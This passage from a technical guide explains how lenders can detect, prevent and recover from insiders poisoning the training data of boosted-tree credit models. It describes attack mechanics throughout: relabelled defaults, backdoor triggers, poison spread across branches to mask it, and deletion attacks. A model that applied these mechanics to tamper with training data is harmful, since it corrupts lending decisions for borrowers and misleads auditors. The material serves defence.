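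SHAP can also explain a model's errors. Lundberg and colleagues trained boosted trees on one year of hospital data to predict how long procedures would take, then simulated three years of use. Partway through, they swapped the codes for operating rooms 6 and 13. The swap was not noticeable in the model's overall error, but the part of the error that SHAP attributed to room 6 jumped immediately. The same method also revealed a real fault in the hospital's records system that nobody had noticed. A lender would have to wait months to run this check, because it would first need to know which borrowers defaulted.

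Attackers can manipulate SHAP plots. *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) lists attacks that distort SHAP explanations of XGBoost models by altering data.

### Retraining without one contributor

If the lender suspects one branch, analyst or data supplier, it can retrain the model without that contributor's records and see what changes.

Suppose a group of 2,000 self-employed borrowers comes equally from five branches, and 15% of the borrowers at each branch defaulted. A clerk at branch C relabels all 60 of that branch's defaults as repaid. If the model predicts the recorded default rate for the group, retraining gives these results:

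| Records left out | Recorded defaults | Predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | 240 of 2,000 | 12% |
| Branch A, B, D or E | 180 of 1,600 | 11.25% |
| Branch C | 240 of 1,600 | 15% |

The predicted risk rises to the 15% seen in the trusted set only when branch C is left out. At the earlier threshold of one in seven, the group would then go from approved to declined. The lender can run the same test by month, leaving out one month's records at a time.

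Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017) turned this idea into a procedure in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*. For each contributor, their method trains one model with that contributor's records and one without, then compares the two on a trusted set. If the model trained without the records does better, the method discards them. This requires one comparison per contributor rather than one per record.

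They also have a version for when there is no trusted set, which evaluates the model on held-back untrusted data. This version must remove the suspect's records from the evaluation data as well as the training data. In their simulation of a simple two-class model, removing the poison from the training data moved the decision boundary from 2.84 to −0.20, close to the true value of 0. Yet measured accuracy fell from 82% to 78%, because the evaluation data still contained the suspect's false labels. Removing those too raised measured accuracy to 93%.

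Baracaldo and colleagues tested the method on support vector machines, not boosted trees, and each simulated contributor was either entirely honest or entirely malicious. Their rule can also flag an honest branch, since a model can do slightly better without that branch's records by chance. Before accusing a branch, a lender should leave out random sets of records of the same size to see how much the results vary. If branch C really had no defaults among 400 self-employed borrowers, removing it would produce exactly the same table, so the lender would have to check the payment records to find out whether that was the case.

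### Estimating the influence of single records

Leave-one-out retraining measures exactly how much the loss on a given test case would change if one training record were missing. It removes each record in turn and retrains the model on the rest. At five seconds per model, this would take nearly six days for a table of 100,000 loans.

Brophy and colleagues compared several shortcuts for boosted trees, most of which assume that removing a record leaves every split in place.

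**LeafRefit**, by Sharchilev and colleagues, keeps the trees' splits and recalculates all the leaf values without the record. **LeafInfluence**, by the same researchers, uses derivatives to estimate the recalculated values, but it still has to trace each change through all the later trees.

**BoostIn**, which Brophy and colleagues adapted from a method for neural networks, ignores these knock-on changes. It gives a training record credit or blame only for the trees in which the record and the test case fall in the same leaf. For each of those trees, it estimates how far the leaf value would move without the record, and multiplies this by how strongly the test case's loss responds to its score:

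influence = sum of d × r × (g + hw) / (H + λ)

- The sum covers only the trees in which the record and the test case share a leaf.
- d is the test case's own gradient, p − y, once that tree has been added.
- r is the learning rate.
- g and h belong to the training record, just before that tree.
- w is the leaf's value, H is the sum of h in the leaf, and λ is the penalty.

A positive total means that the record lowered the loss on the test case. A negative total means that it raised the loss.

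**TreeSim** measures how often two borrowers share a leaf, without using gradients. It gives more weight to leaves with few records, and the result is positive if the borrowers' labels match and negative if they differ. **TREX** uses the same similarity but trains a second, simpler model to set each training record's weight.

### BoostIn on two trees

In the earlier example, six of the 10 borrowers in a leaf defaulted, and an insider relabelled two of those six as repaid, which changed the leaf value to −0.286. The test case is a trusted borrower who defaulted but reaches this leaf, so the model scores that borrower too low. As before, λ is 1, the learning rate is 0.3 and every borrower starts at p = 0.5.

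One of the relabelled records has g = 0.5 and h = 0.25. Without it, the leaf value would rise by about (0.5 − 0.25 × 0.286) / 3.5 = 0.122. After the first tree, the test case has p = 0.479, so d = −0.521. The first tree's contribution is −0.521 × 0.3 × 0.122 = −0.019.

Suppose the two borrowers share a leaf in the second tree, with a value of −0.25 and H = 4. The relabelled record now has g = 0.479 and h = 0.25, and the test case has d = −0.540 after this tree. The contribution is −0.540 × 0.3 × (0.479 − 0.25 × 0.25) / 5 = −0.013.

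The record's total is about −0.033, so it raised the loss on the test case. A correctly labelled default that shares only the first leaf gets +0.026 from that tree and nothing from the second.

The example also shows that BoostIn finds the records that lowered the defaulter's score but doesn't distinguish the false ones from the true ones. The first leaf contains four borrowers who really repaid. They have the same g and h as the two relabelled ones, so they get the same −0.019 from the first tree. Any of them who also share the second leaf will have the same total as the false record.

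### How the methods compared

Brophy and colleagues tested the methods on 22 real tabular datasets of 768 to 250,000 records, using XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and scikit-learn's boosting program. They also tested SubSample, which trains 4,000 models on random subsets of the data and compares the models trained with a given record to those trained without it.

One of the tables is the Taiwanese credit-card data that Hall used. The times below cover setup and scoring every training record against one test case, with models of only 10 to 50 trees.

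| Method | Time on the credit-card table |
|---|---|
| LeafRefit | 9.8 hours |
| LeafInfluence | 9.3 hours |
| Leave-one-out retraining | 54 minutes |
| SubSample | 7 minutes |
| TREX | 0.8 seconds |
| BoostIn | 0.2 seconds |
| TreeSim | 0.07 seconds |

Two of the shortcuts were about ten times slower than the exact method they were meant to replace. LeafRefit and LeafInfluence were so slow that the researchers ran them on only the 13 smaller tables.

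The researchers tested each method by removing the records it ranked as most helpful to a test case, retraining the model, and measuring how much the loss on that case rose. LeafRefit did best, followed closely by BoostIn and LeafInfluence. LeafRefit also did best when the researchers changed the labels of the top-ranked records instead of removing them, but BoostIn did worse than TREX and TreeSim in that test. For whole sets of test cases, BoostIn was the best or among the best. Removing the records it ranked highest raised the loss 2.2 times as much as removing random records. BoostIn is also fast, so it is a sensible default.

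BoostIn looked less impressive in the test closest to poisoning. The researchers flipped 40% of the training labels at random, ranked the records by how much each one worsened predictions on a sample of test cases, and counted the flipped labels in the first 5% to 30% of the list. BoostIn ranked slightly ahead of sorting the training records by loss, but the two methods found similar numbers of flipped labels. Sorting by loss is also easier, because it needs no separate cases with correct labels.

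Like out-of-fold scoring, sorting by loss can miss an insider who relabels every default in one group. BoostIn instead starts from a trusted defaulter in that group, whose loss is high, and should trace that loss to the relabelled records. This is a good reason to expect BoostIn to have a bigger advantage over sorting by loss against insiders, but these experiments did not test it.

### What researchers have added since

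The most useful recent work for boosted trees makes removing records faster. Lin and colleagues' deletion method rebuilds only the branches whose best split has changed substantially. On a credit table with 105,000 training records, deleting 1% of them took 0.36 seconds, compared with 1.8 seconds to train a new LightGBM model and 13 seconds for XGBoost. At that speed, a lender could test hundreds of contributors in a few minutes.

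They tested the method with backdoors on four tables. Adding the poisoned records raised the attack success rate to 100%, and deleting them brought it back to within 1 to 4 percentage points of a clean model's rate. Accuracy on clean records stayed within about 0.4 points of the clean model's. The researchers knew which records to delete, so the test shows that the method can confirm a suspicion but not that it can find the poisoned records. The method also requires the lender to train the model with the researchers' program. *FUTURE* (2025) deletes records differently, by keeping the shape of the trees and adjusting their thresholds, and also uses backdoors to check the result.

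Other new methods for estimating influence are not specific to trees. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) treats a model's predictions as a function of the weights on its training records, and uses limited computation to estimate the effects of those weights. Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, score sets of records together by how much less certain a prediction becomes without them. This could help detect poison spread over many records, but the score is designed to be higher for records that reduce uncertainty, not to find false labels.

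*Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) calculates a range for each SHAP value when the leaf values are uncertain. A tester could set that uncertainty to how far a few flipped labels would move each leaf value, then see which explanations might be due to poison. The ranges assume fixed splits, so they would miss an attack that changes the trees' structure.

### Finding a prediction to start from

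Influence methods explain a prediction that someone already suspects, and an unused backdoor has not yet produced one. Even after a backdoor is used, a borrower who defaults despite a low risk score is not suspicious in itself. If a lender approves 10,000 people who each have a 5% risk of default, about 500 will default without any tampering.

Better starting points are a segment whose scores moved more than in the control runs, a surprisingly cheap loan to an employee's relative, or several defaulters who share an odd combination of values. In *UTrace*, Rose, Lycklama and colleagues (2024) judge the result of a trace by also tracing ordinary mistakes. They accuse a contributor only if the contributor's score is higher than 99.9% of the scores from ordinary mistakes. Their method is for neural networks, but a lender could set a threshold for BoostIn in the same way.

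### Poisoned records that mask one another

Removing one poisoned record, or even all of one contributor's records, may change nothing if the remaining poisoned records have the same effect. Suppose 100 false records carry a trigger, all labelled "repaid", and one genuine borrower with the same values defaulted. If 50 of the false records came from branch C and 50 from branch D, leaving out either branch reduces the share labelled "repaid" only from 100 in 101 to 50 in 51. The backdoor still works, so neither branch appears responsible. Rose and colleagues show that even exact retraining can fail badly when an attacker duplicates the poison across two contributors. Leaving out pairs of contributors would catch this, but with 50 contributors there are 1,225 pairs to test.

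Leave-one-out retraining has the same weakness because it scores each record on its own. In Brophy and colleagues' tests, it reliably found the single record whose removal had the largest effect, but removing the two records it ranked highest had less effect, on average, than removing only the first. Recalculating the scores after each removal improved every method, so a tester should remove the top-ranked record, rescore the rest and repeat.

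BoostIn is less prone to masking because it scores each copy instead of estimating the effect of removing only that copy. The scores still shrink as more copies fall in the same leaf. Summing them by contributor can restore the signal, but a few false records may be missed among a branch's thousands of honest ones. Rose and colleagues address this by averaging only each contributor's highest-scoring records.

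### Influence and intent

Like the outlier screens, influence methods can flag honest but unusual borrowers. If only three farmers in the table ever borrowed for a greenhouse, those three will strongly influence the model's prediction for the next farmer who applies to do so.

Even a false label doesn't prove that anyone lied. A clerk may have misread a payment date, or a script may have changed the label under the clerk's account. The tester should therefore use the list to decide which records to check first. Someone should compare the top 50 records with the original applications and bank payments before investigating who changed them, which requires a reliable change log.

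Deleted records will not appear on that list because they are no longer in the training table, but BoostIn can also score records that the model never trained on. If the lender has an older snapshot of the table, the tester can score the deleted records against the suspect prediction. If nearly all of a branch's deleted loans would have raised the same applicant's score, a routine clean-up is an unlikely explanation.

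## Restricting, recording and undoing changes to training data

A lender can trace a bad prediction to a false record much more easily if it knows who changed the record and what value it held before. Preventing the insider from changing the record is better still. The controls below are in the order a lender would sensibly build them. Most of them appear in *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance that the US National Security Agency wrote with the FBI, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

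### Least access

Least access means giving each account only the permissions it needs. The lender lists every account that can write to the source systems, the label rule, the feature code, the training and test split or the retraining job, and removes any permission that nobody can justify.

Suppose a collections clerk can change the default flag on any of 100,000 past loans but handles only 600 of them. Restricting the clerk to those 600 cuts the maximum number of labels the clerk could poison by more than 99%. Locking each label 30 days after the loan closes cuts it further. Neither rule stops the clerk from entering a false label on an assigned loan.

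A fraud team can make it harder for an analyst to mislabel chosen cases by assigning cases at random. If 20 analysts share the work and one of them wants to mislabel 10 particular cases, there is a 60% chance that none of the 10 reaches that analyst.

Modellers rarely need to write to the training table, so the lender can stop them from editing records by withholding write access, though they can still change the model's settings. Contractors can deliver a file without access to the table, which limits any tampering to one batch but doesn't prevent it. Data engineers are the hardest to restrict because their job is to repair tables. The lender can have them work on copies and give them write access to the real table only for a stated repair, a few hours at a time. The scripts of scheduled jobs need the same protection.

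### Separate duties

Different people should label the cases, build the tables and validate the model. Above all, no account should be able to change both the training and test records, so that a data engineer or modeller cannot hide the damage as the insider did in the earlier example of the self-employed borrowers.

Separating duties does little against a labeller, because false labels enter both the training and test sets. The validation team has to take its test labels from another source, such as the bank's payment ledger, to catch them. Separation also fails when two people collude. A lender with only three data staff can't separate every duty and should start with the test labels.

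### A second person for bulk edits

Under a two-person rule, any edit of more than, say, 50 records waits until a second person approves it. An insider could get around a per-edit limit by splitting 1,000 changes into 25 edits of 40, so the limit should apply to each account's monthly total.

A code change should count towards the limit according to how many records it affects. The system can run the new code on the last snapshot and show the approver how many labels would change, in which direction and for which borrowers. An approver who may accept "limit raised from 90 to 120 days" without question will probably ask why if the summary shows that 2,300 defaults would become repaid loans.

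Reviewing changes before accepting them is the main control on data engineers, and it suits contractors too. For a batch of 5,000 labels, a reviewer can recheck 100 at random. The chance of finding at least one false label is about 87% if 100 of the 5,000 are false, and about 63% if 50 are. Even one wrong label should prompt a larger check, because a deliberate change can look like an honest mistake.

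A labeller who flips ten labels will stay under any workable limit on label changes. How well approval works depends on the approver's attention, which the detection test described earlier can measure.

### Append-only change logs

An append-only log accepts new entries but doesn't let anyone edit or delete old ones. Amazon's advice to its AWS customers, *MLSEC04-BP03 Protect against data poisoning threats*, recommends recording who changed the training data, what they changed and when. The log should also keep the old value so that staff can reverse the change. NSA adds that whoever revises the data should digitally sign the revision with a private key that nobody else holds.

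The log needs protection from administrators, which the lender can provide with cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a piece of data. Changing even one character changes the code, and with a modern hash such as SHA-256, nobody knows a practical way to find different data with the same code. If every log entry includes the hash of the entry before it, an altered entry will no longer match the hash stored in the next one. An administrator who controls the whole log could still recalculate all the later hashes. To guard against this, the lender can send the latest hash each day to another team, which stores it where the administrator can't change it.

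A log may deter people who know about it, but it can't block their changes. It is most useful for identifying a data engineer's edits afterwards. It is less useful against a labeller's false entries, because they look like all the others until someone has a reason to doubt them. If the loan application writes the log, changes that an engineer makes directly in the database won't be recorded, so the database should write the log. When a scheduled job changes the data, the log entry should name the person who last changed the job's script.

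Deletions also need to be recorded and approved. *Hidden Poison* describes an attack on image classifiers in which the attacker adds records that together have almost no effect, then requests the deletion of some of them so that the rest take effect.

### Snapshots and hashes

Before each retraining, the job should save the whole training table, the code version and the settings, and calculate a hash of each. These snapshots need little storage. A table of 100,000 loans with 20 numeric columns takes up about 16 megabytes, so ten years of monthly snapshots would need about 2 gigabytes.

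Suppose that on 3 March a clerk marks a defaulted loan as repaid. On 31 March the job saves a snapshot and sends its hash to an auditor. In April an engineer changes a different label in the saved file. When the auditor recalculates the hash, the mismatch reveals the engineer's change. Repeating the check won't reveal the clerk's false label, because the table already contained it when the job calculated the hash.

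The hash proves that the snapshot has not changed since 31 March, but not that the labels were correct on that day. A digital signature would show whose account entered a label, but it wouldn't prove that the label was correct either. The NSA similarly warns that "content credentials", signed metadata describing a file's origin and edits, can't establish on their own whether the content is true.

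Hashes therefore detect changes that data engineers and modellers make to a snapshot after the job has saved it, but not false labels from labellers, contractor batches that were false on delivery, or engineers' earlier edits to the table.

The NSA recommends checking the database's certificate at every training run, and aborting the run and auditing the database if the check fails. To avoid false alarms, the export script should always write the records in the same order and format, since 45000 and 45000.0 have different hashes. Hashing each record as well as the whole table shows which loan changed.

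### A trusted set held by another team

The last control is a set of records that another team, such as internal audit, has checked against original applications and bank payments. The team stores them where nobody who works on the training data has write access. At 15 minutes per loan, checking 2,000 loans takes 500 hours, so a lender might check 100 a month.

This is the only control here that directly tests whether a record was true when someone entered it. It works against all four insider profiles, provided the insider couldn't also alter the payment records or the trusted set. But it covers only a sample. A random 2,000 of 100,000 labels will include about six flipped labels if an insider flips 300, but has only an 18% chance of including any if a labeller flips ten. The trusted set is therefore more useful for testing models and setting screening thresholds than for finding a careful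 labeller's individual flips.

### What official guidance asks for

The NSA advises organisations to protect data against insider threats from the moment they take it in. For a lender, that protection starts too late, because a clerk can falsify a loan record in the source system long before the training pipeline reads it.

The advice also includes a rule of thumb that gradual changes in a model's performance are more likely to be ordinary drift, and abrupt ones are more likely to be an attack. This could mislead a lender, because a labeller who flips a few labels each month would cause gradual changes.

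NIST's 2025 taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, defines common terms for attacks and mitigations but imposes no duties. A lender that copies its definition of data poisoning into a policy should extend the definition to cover deleting training data.

The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, does create a legal duty. Article 15(5) requires high-risk AI systems to have, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks that manipulate the training data. This requirement isn't limited to attacks by "unauthorised third parties", the phrase used in the paragraph's opening sentence on resilience. A lawyer might argue that the phrase excludes an employee with valid access, but it would be unwise to rely on that argument.

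According to the leasing trade association Leaseurope, systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk. The 2024 text exempts systems that detect financial fraud. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them in July. They will now apply to stand-alone systems, including credit scoring, from 2 December 2027, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. They will apply to AI built into regulated products from 2 August 2028.

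US bank supervisors have moved towards looser guidance. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced the guidance banks had followed since 2011 with the *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). They also withdrew a 1997 bulletin on examining credit scoring models, according to the law firm Orrick's summary, *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026).

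The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents but covers other AI models, so it applies to a gradient-boosted credit model. The agencies expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets and say they won't criticise a bank merely for not following it. They can still act against violations of law or unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk.

The guidance calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by independent experts with enough standing to get a model changed. It also mentions assessing data quality, but its sections on developing, validating and governing models do not cover data poisoning. According to the Federal Reserve, the quality of validation depends on its rigour rather than on how the bank organises its risk function. That is reasonable for honest errors, but even a rigorous validator will miss an attack if the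 insider supplies the test labels.

Neither NSA nor AWS reports testing how often these controls stop an insider, and AWS sells some of the tools it recommends. The mathematics behind hashes is well established, but the case for the other controls rests mostly on expert judgement, so a lender should test them in its own red-team exercise.

### Preserving evidence and rebuilding the table

Once an insider is confirmed to have altered records, the lender should copy the table, the model, the logs, the scripts and the permission lists before correcting the records, because corrections can destroy evidence. It should hash the copies and keep them in storage that the suspect can't reach. It should also stop the scheduled retraining job, suspend the suspect's accounts and change any service-account passwords the suspect knew.

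AWS recommends planning how to return to an earlier model. Switching back can take minutes, but the earlier model may be poisoned too. Until the lender knows whether it is, staff can decide applications from the affected group themselves.

The lender finds the last good snapshot by working back from the first false change, which may have been made months before anyone discovered it. Suppose a reviewer finds false labels in early October and uses the log to trace the first one to 10 March. The snapshot from the end of February is the latest that could be clean. The lender should check it against the trusted set and recheck the suspect's earlier work, because the suspect may have started earlier by another route.

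Restoring the February table would discard seven months of legitimate records, or about 21,000 loans if the lender makes 3,000 a month. The lender can instead start from the February snapshot and reapply every later change in the log except the suspect's. Staff could then check the suspect's changes against the payment records and re-enter the correct ones. If the suspect made 400 changes and each took five minutes to check, the checking would take about 33 hours.

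Deletion is the right repair for invented loans, but when a record is real but its label is false, correcting the label is better. In the earlier attack on self-employed borrowers, deleting the 300 relabelled defaults would leave 1,700 borrowers, all of whom repaid, and the retrained model would still learn that the group never defaults. Restoring the labels would bring the default rate back to 15%.

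### Retraining and machine unlearning

The lender then retrains the model on the corrected table. It should also repeat the choices that the poisoned data may have influenced, including the settings, the features, the number of trees and the approval threshold. Trying 200 combinations of settings at 13 seconds each takes about 45 minutes. The lender can then compare the new model with the poisoned one on trusted records, as described in the previous section. If it knows the trigger, it should score the same cases with and without the trigger.

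Machine unlearning means removing the influence of chosen records from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. *Machine Unlearning for Random Forests* (2020) calls unlearning exact if the result matches what training without those records would have produced. If training is random, each possible model must be as likely as it would be after retraining. Full retraining is the simplest method that meets this definition.

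Removing the effect of poisoned records faster than by retraining the model is difficult for boosted trees, because each tree depends on the ones before it. The faster methods therefore have to be set up before the attack, and a lender that trained an ordinary XGBoost model can't apply them afterwards.

One approach is to store extra statistics during training, as Lin and colleagues do in the deletion method from the previous section. Their method keeps a split while it remains among the best tenth of candidates, so it only approximates full retraining. The table compares the two on a credit dataset of 105,000 records and a physics dataset of 5.5 million, using one processor thread.

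| Method | Time, credit | Memory to train, credit | Time, physics | Memory to train, physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrain XGBoost | 13 seconds | 0.14 GB | 37 minutes | 7.5 GB |
| Retrain CatBoost | 3.4 seconds | 0.13 GB | 5 minutes | 3.1 GB |
| Retrain LightGBM | 1.8 seconds | 0.15 GB | 3.5 minutes | 4.1 GB |
| Delete 1% of records with Lin's method | 0.4 seconds | 1.1 GB | 1.3 minutes | 24 GB |

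On the credit table, the method saved between 1 and 13 seconds but needed at least seven times the memory. Another method in the same tests, DeltaBoost, took 89 seconds to delete one record from that table, far longer than training a new model.

The other approach is to divide the training data into parts, called shards, train a separate model on each, and combine the models' outputs into a final prediction. To remove a record, the lender retrains only the model whose shard contained it. Magalhães, Maia and colleagues (2026) tested this with five shards in *Machine Unlearning for the XGBoost Model with Network Intrusion Datasets*. They planted a backdoor in 0.01% of the training records by setting three features to trigger values and changing the label.

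Their results support full retraining. On the larger dataset, with 2.2 million records, retraining an ordinary XGBoost model without the poisoned records took 4 seconds and cut the attack success rate from 100% to 0.09%. Unlearning took between 0.5 and 0.7 seconds, so it saved about 3 seconds. On the smaller dataset, retraining cut the attack success rate from almost 100% to 6%.

Magalhães and colleagues also put all the poisoned records in one shard, and say that spreading them over several would require retraining the model for each of those shards. An insider's records would usually be spread out. If 224 poisoned records, the number in the larger test, were placed at random, all five shards would almost certainly contain some. A lender could group records by branch or contractor to keep one insider's work in one shard, but each model would then learn from a less varied set of borrowers.

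Approximate unlearning can also fail to remove the effects of poisoning. In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) gave eight unlearning methods the complete list of poisoned samples, and none reversed every attack. They tested image and language models, so the failure rates don't carry over to trees. The result is still a good reason to check any unlearned model against a fully retrained one, but a lender that has done the retraining may as well use the retrained model.

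Full retraining is usually the safer choice for a table of ordinary size. It works with any program, needs no preparation and handles corrected labels as easily as deleted records. Unlearning makes more sense for tables with many millions of records, or when an investigator wants to test removing hundreds of contributors one at a time.

### Reviewing the poisoned model's decisions

Replacing the poisoned model with a clean one doesn't undo the decisions the poisoned model made. The lender should use the clean model to rescore every application from the affected period, with the applicant's details and the approval threshold from that time. Suppose there were 12,000 applications, and the clean model would have refused 80 that the poisoned model approved and approved 10 that the poisoned model refused. Some of these 90 may be borderline cases where any retraining could change the decision,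 so the lender should rescore all 90 with several clean models.

The 10 refused applicants should get a new decision. The lender has already paid out the 80 loans, but it can estimate the losses and look for connections between the borrowers and the suspect, since a loan to the suspect's cousin, for example, may explain the motive.

The poisoned model's decisions also affect future training data. If it refused nearly everyone in some group for seven months, the table will contain almost no loans to that group from those months, and correcting labels can't fill the gap. The lender should note the affected period in the snapshot's documentation. It should also find out which other models were trained on the same table or used the poisoned model's score as a feature, because those need retraining too.

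## Training a model that a few records cannot move far

Some false records will get past every permission, screen and log. A lender can limit the harm they do by changing how it trains the model. One way is to limit how closely a single boosted model can fit a few records. Another is to train many models on separate parts of the table and combine their predictions by vote. Voting can provide a certificate for an individual decision, which is a proof that the decision will stay the same if someone alters up to a stated number of records.

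### Monotonic constraints

A modeller can set a monotonic constraint so that predicted risk never falls as late payments rise, with other features held fixed. XGBoost then rejects any split on late payments that would give the right-hand side a lower value than the left. It also uses the midpoint of the two values as an upper limit for all later leaves on the left and a lower limit for those on the right. As late payments rise, the output of each tree therefore rises or stays level, and so does the sum of the trees' outputs.

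Suppose a dataset has 400 borrowers, 100 each with two, three, four and five late payments. Of the 100 with four, 35 defaulted, and an insider relabels 30 of those defaults as repaid. The last two columns of the table show the closest possible fit to the recorded labels.

| Late payments | True default rate | Recorded default rate | Fit without constraint | Fit with constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
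| 2 | 15% | 15% | 15% | 15% |
| 3 | 25% | 25% | 25% | 15% |
| 4 | 35% | 5% | 5% | 15% |
| 5 | 45% | 45% | 45% | 45% |

Without the constraint, the predicted risk dips at four late payments, so a lender that declines anyone whose risk is above one in seven (14.3%) would approve applicants with four. The constraint prevents the dip, so the closest fit averages the false rate at four late payments with the rate at three, and the lender still declines these applicants.

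The false labels still lower the score at three late payments from 25% to 15%. If the insider relabels all 35 defaults, the closest constrained fit is 13.3% for everyone with two, three or four late payments, and the lender approves them all. The constraint makes a narrow attack harder, but an attack that succeeds also affects the neighbouring borrowers.

Constraints can weaken a backdoor in the same way. If a constraint prevents predicted risk from falling as the loan amount rises, a model that scores boat loans of exactly $9,000 as safe must score smaller boat loans as at least equally safe. Genuine defaults on those smaller loans then make the trigger harder to learn.

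The loss in accuracy can be small, as it was for Hall's credit-card models. A wrong constraint reduces accuracy more, because it also prevents the model from learning a real dip.

### Penalties, leaf size and noise-tolerant losses

A higher penalty λ and a larger minimum leaf size both limit the effect of a few flipped labels in a sparse leaf. They should hinder a backdoor that relies on 20 records much more than an attack that relabels 300 defaults in a group of 2,000. They can also make scores less accurate for small groups of honest customers. If every leaf must hold at least 500 records, a lender's 300 farmers can never have a leaf of their own, and the model will score them partly on other people's defaults.

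A noise-tolerant loss function reduces the pull of records whose labels the model assigns a very low probability. In the earlier example at p = 0.9, a default relabelled as repaid pulled nine times as hard as a correctly labelled one. The simplest noise-tolerant loss is the gap between the label and the prediction, |y − p|. Its gradient with respect to the log-odds has size p(1 − p), which is 0.09 for both records, so one correct label cancels one false one.

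Unfortunately, this loss is useless for estimating risk. In a leaf where 30% of borrowers defaulted, a prediction of zero minimises the average gap, because most of them repaid. A compromise is

loss = 2(1 − √q)

where q is the probability that the model gives to the recorded label. The gradient now has size √q(1 − q), so the false label pulls three times as hard as a correct one instead of nine times. But the loss still distorts the probabilities by squaring the odds. A group with a true default rate of 15% would get a score of about 3%, and the lender would have to lower its threshold from 14.3% to 2.7% to make the same decisions.

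The compromise loss also has a negative second derivative when q is below one third. A leaf full of such records can have a negative H, which breaks XGBoost's formula for leaf values. The modeller therefore needs a program that can handle negative second derivatives, such as Robust-GBDT by Luo, Quan and Xu, rather than just a new loss formula.

No loss function helps when an insider has relabelled every default in a group, because the false labels are then consistent. If most of the group's labels are false, a noise-tolerant loss may make things worse by treating the few true ones as noise.

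There is little direct evidence that any of these measures stops an insider. Neither Hall's demonstration nor O'Reilly's *Red-Teaming XGBoost* isolates the effect of constraints, and researchers have mostly tested noise-tolerant losses on random errors. A lender that tests these measures should choose the settings on trusted data, because tuning on poisoned validation data could favour the settings that best fit the poison.

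### What a vote can prove

A majority vote among models trained on separate parts of the data gives a guarantee that holds however the attacker chooses the records. Suppose the lender divides its 100,000 loans into 50 parts of 2,000, trains a boosted model on each part, and approves an applicant if most of the models would. For one applicant, 38 models vote to approve and 12 to refuse.

Each loan is in only one part, so an insider who alters one record can change only one model. The proof assumes the worst case, in which a single altered record always reverses that model's vote. After 12 changed votes, approval still leads by 26 to 24. A thirteenth ties the vote at 25 to 25. If the lender refuses applicants on a tie, this approval is certain to survive 12 altered records but not 13. A refusal by 38 votes to 12 would survive 13.

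Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning*, set out the general rule, which comes from work by Levine and Feizi in 2021:

certified number = (a − b − t) / 2, rounded down

- a is the number of votes for the winner.
- b is the number of votes for the runner-up.
- t is 1 if a tie goes to the runner-up and 0 if it goes to the winner.

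The proof works for any kind of model, including XGBoost, and for a table that someone has already poisoned. If up to 12 of the labels behind a 38 to 12 approval are false, models trained on the correct labels would have approved the same applicant. The false labels therefore didn't cause the approval, though it could still have been unwise.

The certificate is not useful when an insider can alter many records. Even if the vote is unanimous, the lender needs 101 models to guarantee that 50 altered records cannot change the result, which leaves each model about 990 loans to train on, including about 99 defaults. To guarantee the same for the 1,000 records that a data engineer might alter, the lender would need 2,001 models, each trained on about 50 loans, including about five defaults. Voting therefore protects much better against a labeller who can flip ten labels unnoticed than against an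 engineer with access to the whole table.

Grouping the loans by branch would help against an insider who can alter records at only one branch. With one model per branch, that person controls one vote in 50, however many records they alter. But each model learns from only one branch's customers and may do badly on everyone else's.

The proof also requires that nothing else connects the models. If all 50 use the same validation set for early stopping, one false label in that set could change every model. A feature calculated from the whole table, such as a borrower's income rank, causes the same problem. *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2022) adds that training must be reproducible, because otherwise the votes could change without any attack. Fixing the random seeds makes training reproducible.

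A vote also gives only a decision. A lender that needs a risk score for pricing could use the median of the 50 models' scores, because altering 12 models can move the median by at most 12 places in the original ranking of scores.

### Why an edit can count twice

A common way to divide the records is to hash each one, divide the hash by 50 and use the remainder as the part number. Suppose an insider changes a borrower's income from 45,000 to 46,000. The new hash will probably move the loan, say from part 7 to part 31. Model 7 loses a record and model 31 gains a false one, so a single edit can change two votes.

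Chen and colleagues therefore count an insertion or a deletion once and an edit twice. The approval that survives 12 changed votes is safe against 12 invented loans but only six edited ones. A label flip also counts twice if the hash includes the label.

The lender can avoid this by hashing only the loan number, which stays the same when someone edits the income or the label. Each edit then affects one model again, provided the insider can't change loan numbers.

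### Forests that vote

Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Random Forest Against Untargeted Data Poisoning*, trained 3 to 21 random forests on separate parts of each of four datasets and took a majority vote. They randomly flipped 10% to 35% of the training labels and averaged the results of five runs. The table compares the accuracy of one ordinary forest with that of the majority vote of 21.

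| Dataset | No flips, 1 forest | No flips, 21 forests | 10% flipped, 1 forest | 10% flipped, 21 forests | 35% flipped, 1 forest | 35% flipped, 21 forests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Musk molecules | 91.9% | 88.2% | 88.4% | 89.0% | 69.5% | 81.4% |
| Android malware | 98.8% | 97.1% | 96.5% | 97.2% | 76.3% | 96.2% |
| Spam | 94.9% | 90.1% | 91.7% | 90.5% | 77.5% | 90.2% |
| Eye disease | 69.9% | 67.6% | 68.1% | 66.2% | 52.3% | 58.3% |

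Voting was very effective when 35% of the labels were false, especially on malware. At 10%, it made little difference, and the single forest was still more accurate on two of the four tables. With no false labels, voting lowered accuracy by 1.7 to 4.8 percentage points because each forest learned from so few records. Three forests were a better choice against a moderate attack on the spam table. Their accuracy was 93.4% with clean labels and 93.1% with 10% flipped.

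A labeller who sets 4.4% of a lender's labels in a year could not reach even the lowest budget tested. At budgets that small, splitting the data may well do more harm than good.

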